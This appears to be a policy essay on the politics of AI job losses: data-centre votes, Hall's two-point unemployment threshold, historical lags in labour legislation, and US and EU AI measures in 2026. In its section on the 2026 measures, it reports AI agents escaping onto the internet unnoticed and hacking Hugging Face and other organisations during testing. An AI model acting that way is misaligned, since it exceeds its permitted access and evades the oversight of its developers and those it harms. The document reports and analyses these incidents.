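Fear of job losses probably played some part, and Cameron reports that it fuels opposition to AI in general. But the timing gives little reason to think it was the main cause. Employers blamed AI for only 1,265 job cuts in October, and Challenger published the much higher November figure a month after the election. A data centre also brings building work, so people worried about local jobs have a reason to vote for one.

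Low unemployment may have helped opponents of data centres. A town gives up less by refusing a construction project when its builders are already busy than when hundreds of them are jobless. This is the leverage argument applied to a town instead of a union. Nobody seems to have tested it on data centres, but if it holds, resistance is easier to mount when jobs are plentiful, which is the reverse of the usual claim.

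The remaining two motives are distrust of AI companies and fear of AI itself. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulation was clearly linked to perceived risk but had no significant link with trust in technology firms. Voting against a data centre is an indirect way to make AI safer, because the company can build it in the next county, but it may have been the only vote on AI that people were offered.

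Electricity prices and land use best explain why the fights took place where they did. Precinct results could help separate voters' motives. If voters objected to the building, opposition should fall quickly with distance from the site. If they objected to their bills, opposition should be about equally strong across an electricity company's service area. If they feared for their jobs, it should be stronger in neighbourhoods with more programmers and customer-service staff, after allowing for distance and bills.

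### Hall's two-point threshold

Hall predicts in the same essay that the real populist backlash will start if and when unemployment rises by at least two percentage points and the public has a clear story that AI is to blame. By backlash he means concrete demands for punitive policies rather than unease.

Hall bases the number on presidential elections. Recent estimates suggest that when unemployment rises by one point, the president's party loses about one point of the vote. A two-point rise before 2028 would therefore reduce the Republican vote by about two points, and he notes that a swing that size would have turned Trump's 2024 victory into a defeat. He expects the anger to spread well beyond people who lose their jobs, because voters judge the economy partly by how their neighbours and people like them are doing.

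Hall calls the number arbitrary and says he is speculating. He points out that the estimates come mostly from ordinary downturns, in which output and employment fall together, whereas AI companies predict that jobs will disappear while the economy booms. He thinks voters shut out of a boom would be furious and would demand bans on AI in particular industries and much higher taxes on AI companies.

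By Hall's reasoning, a one-point rise in unemployment could be enough to decide a close election, so the voting arithmetic does not really support a threshold of two points. Kamala Harris would have won in 2024 if she had carried Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin. Trump's largest margin in those states was 1.7 points, in Pennsylvania, so a shift of about 0.9 points from him to her would have changed the result.

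A more serious problem is that voters who punish the president's party do not necessarily want limits on AI. Both of Hall's conditions, with automation or offshoring in place of AI, have held at least twice since the Second World War. Voters punished the president's party in the slump of 1958, but the eventual result was retraining and aid for depressed areas. The jobless recovery of 2003 led to a few laws on offshoring, nearly all limited to public contracts. Two cases cannot settle the matter, and AI may displace far more people than either shock did. But they suggest that a two-point rise is more likely to bring help for workers than limits on the technology.

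The unemployment rate could also understate the damage. If people displaced by AI stop looking for work, as many did in the towns that lost factories to Chinese imports, anger could grow while the official rate stays well below Hall's threshold. The economists whose forecasts he cites expect unemployment of only 6% in 2030 even if AI advances rapidly, two points above the November 2026 rate. They expect a larger fall in the share of people who work or look for work.

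Unemployment had fallen to 4.1% in October, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If Hall's forecast means that no backlash can start before unemployment rises by two points, and the autumn's data-centre votes were a backlash against AI, then the forecast was wrong within six months.

Hall's own definition makes it difficult for him to answer that the votes were about local building, because a vote to block construction is a concrete demand that punishes AI companies, whatever the voters' reasons. He also lists bans on new data centres among the bad policies that a populist wave might produce. In May, Graham Platner, a Senate candidate in Maine, had already said he would support "anything" that slowed their construction.

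The backlash probably comes in two kinds, only one of which has begun. The votes were organized resistance to building AI infrastructure, and they came when unemployment was low. The other kind, the backlash over jobs that Hall forecast, has not started because few people have lost their jobs to AI, so that part of his forecast remains untested. Either kind can slow the technology.

### AI and party choice

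In 2020 the Democratic candidate Andrew Yang campaigned for president on jobs lost to automation and won few votes. Unemployment was about 3.5% when he dropped out. Six years later, reactions to AI still do not divide neatly by party. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between left-right ideology and support for regulating AI. Hall examined American polls with more specific questions and found Democrats clearly more willing than Republicans to intervene in the economy.

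How people value their work may shape their reaction to AI as much as ideology does. In his four-country survey, Jacobs found that people who worked mainly for the money took the most negative view of AI's political effects and were the most in favour of redistribution and of dismantling existing political institutions. When AI threatened their industry, workers who cared about more than pay showed the largest rise in pessimism and became more likely to call the political system "rigged". Higher benefits might therefore win over people who work mainly for the money but do much less for the rest.

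Jacobs also found that workers who thought AI likely to take their job would give it up for a smaller guaranteed income than other workers would. For each standard deviation increase in perceived threat, the income they would accept fell by two to four percentage points of their salary. They may have been resigned to losing the job, which would make resistance less likely. However, pessimistic people might both expect the worst from AI and settle for less, which Jacobs says his data cannot rule out.

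The best evidence on actual votes concerns places where AI created jobs. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025), in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, compared American counties in the presidential elections of 2020 and 2024. They measured adoption with what they call "AI labor market tightness", which differs from tightness in the usual sense. General tightness is the number of vacancies per unemployed person. Their measure is the share of that tightness that comes from AI jobs:

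AI share = (AI vacancies ÷ unemployed people) ÷ (all vacancies ÷ unemployed people)

The number of unemployed people cancels out, so the measure is in effect the share of job advertisements that are for AI work. In an invented example, two counties each have 1,000 unemployed people. The first has 1,000 vacancies, 10 of them for AI jobs, and the second has 2,000 vacancies, two of them for AI jobs. The second county has the tighter job market, but its AI share is only 0.1%, compared with 1% in the first.

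An increase of one standard deviation in the AI share of vacancies, about 0.1%, raised the Democratic vote share by 3.4 percentage points. The effect was about 5 points in Republican-leaning areas and 2 points in Democratic strongholds. Antoniades and colleagues suggest that moderate voters rewarded the party in the White House for a good local economy, and that AI jobs attracted graduates, who tend to vote Democratic. In a separate national survey, moderates accounted for most of the increase in support for Biden and reported less unemployment.

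Researchers found the opposite for robots, which moved votes to the right. This may be because robots mostly removed jobs from the places researchers studied, while early AI adoption mostly added jobs.

The effect looks large for such a small change in job advertisements, and the design makes it hard to be sure of the cause. Antoniades and colleagues use a shift-share method whose shift, the release of ChatGPT, reached every county at once, so the method works only if counties with many AI-related occupations would otherwise have voted like the rest. Those counties also have many graduates, who had been moving towards the Democrats for other reasons. The researchers controlled for robots, imports, Covid-19 and local economic conditions, and as a check they used the change from 2016 to 2020, before firms widely adopted AI.

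Their study does not estimate how the overall tightness of the labour market changes the reaction to AI. They expect a slack job market to turn voters against the party in power, but in the period they studied AI was bringing in work and displacing few workers. The 2024 election alone cannot separate a reward for the president's party from a shift to the left, because the president was a Democrat. The 2028 election will make the two easier to distinguish. If AI is still creating local jobs by then, the reward should go to the Republicans, while the graduates who moved in for those jobs should still favour the Democrats.

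## What the record implies for the timing of AI rules

Legislatures tend to act on a subject in bursts. The political scientist John Kingdon explained why in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), using three largely independent streams: the problems officials are paying attention to, the proposals specialists have already worked out, and the politics of the moment, such as who holds office. When the three come together, a policy window opens and a previously blocked law can pass. The window usually closes quickly, because attention moves on or the people in office change. American aid for depressed areas followed this pattern. Senator Douglas had a bill in 1955, the recession of 1958 made the problem urgent, and Kennedy's election removed the threat of a veto.

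David Collingridge described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). A technology is easiest to change while it is new, but people then know little about the harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, employers, workers and customers have organized themselves around the technology, so changing it is slow and expensive. Hobsbawm's English mill owners, for example, had recruited new workers for their machines before the next slump gave anyone a strong reason to object. Collingridge advised preferring choices that people can reverse cheaply.

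Together, the two ideas suggest a problem for anyone who hopes that job losses will build support for AI rules. Losses large enough to create a political opening for those rules would probably come after companies had built their work around AI.

### How long the laws took

The table gives the time from peak unemployment to the main law or order in five of the historical cases. For the Swing riots, which have no unemployment rate, the starting point is the riots.

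| Shock | Peak | Main law or order | Lag | Who gained most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farm slump and Swing riots | Late 1830 (riots) | Poor Law Amendment Act, August 1834 | Nearly 4 years | Property owners who paid for poor relief |
| Depression | 1933 | National Industrial Recovery Act, June 1933 | Months at most | Owners who wanted less competition, workers on public projects |
| Automation scare | May 1961 | Aid for depressed areas, May 1961; retraining act, March 1962 | 0 and 10 months | Depressed areas, unemployed people who could train |
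| Offshoring | June 2003 | Limit on federal contractors, January 2004 | 7 months | Americans working on federal contracts |
| Chinese imports | 2010 | Tariffs, 2018 | About 8 years | Protected industries, though not their employment |

The two laws of 1961 and 1962 passed quickly because supporters already had a bill for one and a state programme to copy for the other. The automation commission had neither. Congress created it 39 months after unemployment peaked, and it published its proposals 18 months later, after the job market had recovered.

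Elections also affect the lags. Roosevelt and Kennedy had each been in office for only a few months when they signed their first laws on the list. Congress first passed aid for depressed areas during the 1958 recession, but it did not become law until Kennedy signed it nearly three years later. Five cases are too few to predict when a law will pass, but they show that high unemployment is not enough to produce one while the president is willing to veto it.

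Few of these measures mainly helped the people who had lost their jobs. The retraining act is the main exception.

### Which rules a jobs backlash would bring

Rules on AI come in at least three kinds. Some support displaced workers, for example through retraining or longer unemployment benefits. Others limit the use of AI in place of people, as the Hollywood writers' contract does. Safety rules apply to the most capable models, and might require tests before release or forbid certain kinds of training. These rules address different problems. A company can replace its call centre with a two-year-old model, which a safety rule for next year's models would not prevent. Retraining the call centre's staff would not make new models safer either.

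Based on the historical record, a jobs backlash would mostly bring support for workers. Limits on machines or foreign labour were rarer, and those that passed mostly covered public contracts. None of the cases produced anything like a safety rule.

Politicians are not yet offering much support, however. *Meeting the Coming Wave* classified proposals on AI and work made by speakers in 33 parliaments between 2023 and 2026. Of these, 55.2% concerned investment and faster adoption, 21.8% regulation or restriction, 20.6% training, and only 2.3% compensation. Even in 2026, AI and work took up less than 1% of all speeches. Compensation may be rare only because few people have lost anything yet. The historical laws also came after the losses.

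The study also found that radical-left parties most clearly supported restricting AI, while social democrats leaned towards adopting it and greens were evenly divided. Radical-right parties, like the mainstream right, favoured AI, although workers exposed to robots are more likely to vote for the radical right. Parties in government were more favourable to AI than parties in opposition, after allowing for ideology and country.

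American state legislatures have been similarly cautious. Hall collected three years of state bills on AI and found that those about work would mostly have limited the monitoring of workers or the use of AI in hiring and firing. Republicans tended to propose data collection and workforce planning. He found no state or federal bill that proposed populist measures to address job losses on the scale AI companies were predicting.

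That changed somewhat in June 2026, when Senator Bernie Sanders proposed giving the public a half stake in the largest AI companies. He cited the threat to jobs as one reason, along with privacy and mental health, according to *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office.

### What opened the windows of 2026

The proposals that moved furthest in 2026 had little to do with jobs. On 2 June President Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for reviewing the most advanced models. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the order was meant to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country ahead in AI. In September a group of advocates asked Trump to publish the framework. Their letter, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*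 (2026), describes it as a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

Despite its commitment to deregulation, the administration had also taken a regulatory approach to the AI company Anthropic, according to The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026). Anthropic had refused to remove protections from its technology. The dispute was over the government's use of AI, and neither hacking nor job losses explains it.

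OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic said that its Claude model had attacked three organizations during testing. The June order also concerns AI and hacking, but these disclosures cannot have prompted it because they came later.

They were central to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced on 3 September. The press release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, describes more than 1,000 OpenAI agents that got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. The press release does not mention job losses.

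The bill would ban AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison, according to Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit their plans to the department before development and get its approval before public release.

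Sanders has campaigned on jobs for longer than on rogue agents. In October 2025 he published a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade. *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, reports that he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had also proposed a halt to data centre construction, for which she cited surveillance, sexual deepfakes and electricity bills. He therefore probably wanted to restrict AI before the incidents, which gave him a stronger argument for doing so. Kingdon expected advocates to use events in this way.

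A narrower proposal would ban recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI. Representative Ro Khanna said in late September that he would introduce a bill to ban it temporarily, citing the risk of extinction, according to Common Dreams' *Citing 'Civilizational Extinction Risk,' Khanna to Intro Bill to Ban Recursive AI* (2026). Casar took up the idea in November, apparently in response to an estimate made a day earlier by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate on well-specified tasks, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Casar wants a "skinny bill" and thinks some Republicans might support it, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026).

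On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page agreement. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight among its commitments. The companies also promised to keep their tools from hacking into systems, which clearly reflects the summer's incidents. But *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) also describes opposition to data centres as a problem for Republicans before the November elections. In a September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73% of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) notes that the accord leaves room for later laws.

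The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024, when EU unemployment was about 6%, close to its lowest on record. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the hacks, and it may open formal investigations in December or January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

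*‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies, because it exempts research and the agents escaped during tests. The incidents therefore determined when the EU would first use its powers and against whom, but not what the powers were. The research exemption also illustrates Collingridge's point, because the legislators wrote the Act before they knew that a model could do damage while its developer was still testing it.

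| Measure | What prompted it | Role of job losses | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US order on reviewing models, June | Cybersecurity | None stated | In force, voluntary |
| Public stake in AI companies, June | Jobs, privacy, concentrated wealth | Large | Bill |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | Agents that escaped and hacked | None in the announcement | Bill |
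| White House accord, September | Agent hacks, data-centre opposition | None stated | Signed, voluntary |
| Ban on recursive self-improvement, September–November | Extinction risk, faster AI progress | None stated | Proposal |
| EU inquiries, October | Agent hacks | None | Under a binding law |

The three measures that have taken effect all concern security, and none needed a new law in 2026. Trump used an order and a voluntary pact, and the Commission used an existing statute, much as Trump used existing trade powers in 2018. The same summer's incidents led to responses as different as a proposed ban, a one-page pledge and a set of legal inquiries. The incidents therefore affected the timing of the responses more than their content, which depended on who held office and which powers they already had.

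Britain's experience also suggests that an alarming event is not enough to produce a law. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) reports that the release of ChatGPT increased doubts about the government's light-touch approach. The government created an AI Safety Institute and held an international summit in 2023, but did not regulate the development of the most advanced models. A new government promised such regulation in 2024 but had not yet acted when the paper was written.

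### Would anger over jobs help safety rules?

Anger over jobs might give safety rules the popular support they need. People who fear losing their jobs and people who fear a catastrophe would blame the same few companies, and one bill can serve both groups. A serious incident might also get more attention if the public already distrusts the industry.

In *AI & Jobs*, Leicht warns against counting on this because he expects job fears to push the parties apart. Democrats can fit AI into their existing case against large corporations, and the people whose jobs are most exposed, who tend to be young, urban office workers, mostly vote for them. Republicans have allied themselves with technology executives, and as the governing party they would gain little by attacking something they have encouraged. They can also point to construction and factory jobs. If AI rules became the Democratic answer to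 job losses, he argues, Republicans would have a strong reason to oppose them.

Safety rules currently have some support in both parties. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Proposal Would Forbid 'AI Oligarchs From Building Machines'* (2026) mentions a bipartisan Stop Rogue AI Act, based on voluntary guidelines from the federal standards agency. If job losses divided the parties over AI in general, modest bills like this one could lose their Republican sponsors.

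The parliamentary evidence supports Leicht on the general effect of holding office, since governing parties everywhere tend to favour AI. It also suggests that his forecast could become outdated if a Democrat wins the presidency in 2028, because the party will then be answerable for AI's effects and may become less hostile to it. He also wrote before AI agents had broken into other companies' systems, and those break-ins gave Republicans a reason to regulate AI that is unrelated to jobs.

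Mass layoffs seem more likely to crowd out AI safety rules than to help them pass, unless someone has drafted the rules in advance. Congress has limited time, and members facing mass layoffs would put benefits first. But drug regulation shows that a prepared bill can pass quickly. Reformers introduced a bill for stricter American drug laws in 1933, and it made little progress until an untested medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937. Congress passed the law the following June. Unemployment was very high throughout those years, so it did not prevent a safety law, although it did not produce one either.

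### Three possible futures

If hiring and firing both stay low, the pressure will probably come from the same people as in 2026. Cameron reports that Goldman Sachs expects such a market to last through 2027, with AI displacing more people afterwards. Graduates who cannot find a first job have no workplace to organize in. Unions with strong bargaining positions could win limits in their contracts, and towns could keep voting against data centres.

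In Congress the push would come from safety groups and progressive Democrats. Greg Casar will again lead the Congressional Progressive Caucus, which has more than 100 members, and will meet weekly with the incoming Speaker, Hakeem Jeffries (Birenbaum, 2026, *Greg Casar lays out progressive agenda for Democratic majority*). The new Congress starts in January 2027, but Trump can veto its bills for another two years. A narrow safety bill with Republican votes therefore has a better chance than a ban, and its best moment would be just after another incident. Large programmes for displaced workers would have little chance, like the automation commission's proposals of 1966.

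In a recession, people could start to blame AI within months, since employers tend to make automation layoffs in downturns. Suppose unemployment starts to rise in 2027 and peaks in mid-2028. If Congress took as long to act as it did in 1961–62 and 2003–04, it would pass longer unemployment benefits and retraining between mid-2028 and mid-2029. If Trump vetoed them, as Eisenhower vetoed aid for depressed areas, they would have to wait for the next president in January 2029. State legislatures would probably introduce many bills to limit AI and pass a few, mostly on public contracts. Unions would have less leverage over employers and would look to governments for help.

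In a recession, some of the layoffs blamed on AI would come from weak sales, so demands for limits on AI might fade with the recovery, leaving campaigners perhaps a year or two to win them. The anger could last longer if the recession began with a crash in AI investment and governments rescued AI companies with public money, because voters would have someone to blame, as they did after banking crises.

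Hall points out that fast growth with rising joblessness has no close American precedent, since the effect of Chinese imports was much smaller. He compares it to the Industrial Revolution, when politics took most of a century to adjust. The 1964 tax cut would be a poor model, because people would be out of work despite strong demand. Supporters of redistribution could argue that the country had plenty of money to share. But Hall thinks the New Deal was possible partly because the Depression had hurt the rich too, and in this future the owners of AI companies would be richer than ever.

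Computer programmers, customer service staff and data entry workers might be the first to press for change. They work mostly in large cities, and five states account for about half of American use of Claude but only 38% of the working-age population. People can organize more easily when their losses are concentrated, so this group could get a hearing sooner than the scattered workers of the other two futures. Hall expects demands for higher taxes, bans in particular industries, a requirement that workers consent to automation, and possibly the break-up of the largest companies.

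Safety rules might then pass alongside limits on job replacement, since safety campaigners also worry about AI that can do most office work. But the rules would come late, because the models would already exist and many companies would depend on them.

AI Frontiers' *A Roadmap for the Upcoming Labor Transition* treats the milder and more drastic forecasts as stages of one transition. It predicts a near future like earlier waves of automation, only faster, followed by a large restructuring of the economy. If this is right, a government could face the three futures one after another, and a law written for one might work badly in the next.

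### Whether to act before the jobs go

Some people want to legislate while jobs are plentiful, because lawmakers would not be writing rules in a panic and companies would not yet have reorganized around AI. Casar argues that no other industry gets to rely on voluntary commitments based on its own tolerance for risk. Partnership on AI's *Planning for more than one future* reports that workshop participants outside the United States also preferred addressing risks before deployment to pausing agents already in use.

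Early rules can be badly aimed. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would outlaw any system with one of six traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. The first trait is the ability to automate AI research or greatly speed it up. Reason points out that the bill's sponsors say today's models can automate research, so the bill would ban AI that leading companies already have. Supporters might reply that the pause is meant to stop such research, but a law that made current products illegal would face much stronger opposition than one that applied only to future models.

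Others would wait for evidence. The economists in the survey Hall cites expect unemployment of around 5%, and the alarm of the early 1960s faded once demand recovered. Waiting makes most sense for worker support, because a government can compensate people after they lose their jobs, although some will struggle for months first. It makes less sense for limits on replacing people, which become harder to impose once employers have dismissed their staff, and for safety rules it could mean waiting for a disaster.

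Hall has some sympathy for waiting but thinks governments in a crisis adopt whatever ideas are already available. He proposes measuring AI's effects on jobs better, and adopting laws or commitments that take effect automatically under set conditions. For example, AI companies could agree in advance to share profits and compensate displaced workers if unemployment reached a certain level. He distrusts the broader offers companies have made, such as OpenAI's suggestion of a 32-hour week, because lasting settlements have usually come from conflict between groups with real power.

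A trigger based on unemployment can miss job losses, because people who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. In a hypothetical town with 1,000 people of working age, 770 have jobs and 32 are looking for one, so unemployment is 32 ÷ 802, or 4.0%. If AI eliminates 30 jobs and all 30 people look for work, unemployment rises to 62 ÷ 802, or 7.7%. If half of them stop looking, it rises to 47 ÷ 787, or just under 6.0%, which narrowly misses a trigger set at a two-point rise. In both cases the share of working-age people with jobs falls from 77% to 74%, so that share would be the better measure.

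Existing triggers have had problems. Since 1970 a federal programme has automatically extended unemployment benefits in states where unemployment is both high and clearly higher than in the previous two years. After the financial crisis, unemployment stayed high for so long that states stopped meeting the second condition, and Congress had to change the comparison to keep the payments going.

The Pacific dockworkers' pay guarantee was also a trigger, and they exchanged it for cash in 1966, just before containers sharply reduced their hours. A trigger is easy to give up in good times, when it looks unnecessary. Safety rules would need a different trigger, based on what models can do or on incidents. Several AI companies have promised to pause if their models become too dangerous, but each decides for itself when that has happened.

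Korinek (2023) advised policymakers to plan for several futures, from business as usual to AI with human-level abilities, because nobody knew which would arrive. In 2026 he and Era Dabla-Norris compared two of them for the Peterson Institute for International Economics, a think tank. In one, AI displaces workers on a large scale. In the other, according to Cameron's summary, regulation and public scepticism keep AI from spreading everywhere, and the effects on jobs stay manageable.

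The second future is a weak reason to delay new laws, because it depends on people continuing to resist AI. If legislators relied on friction and the public then got used to AI, much of that friction would disappear. Friction also protects jobs more than it protects safety. Slow adoption by banks and hospitals would protect their staff, but the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so while OpenAI was still testing them, so the break-in did not depend on customers adopting them.
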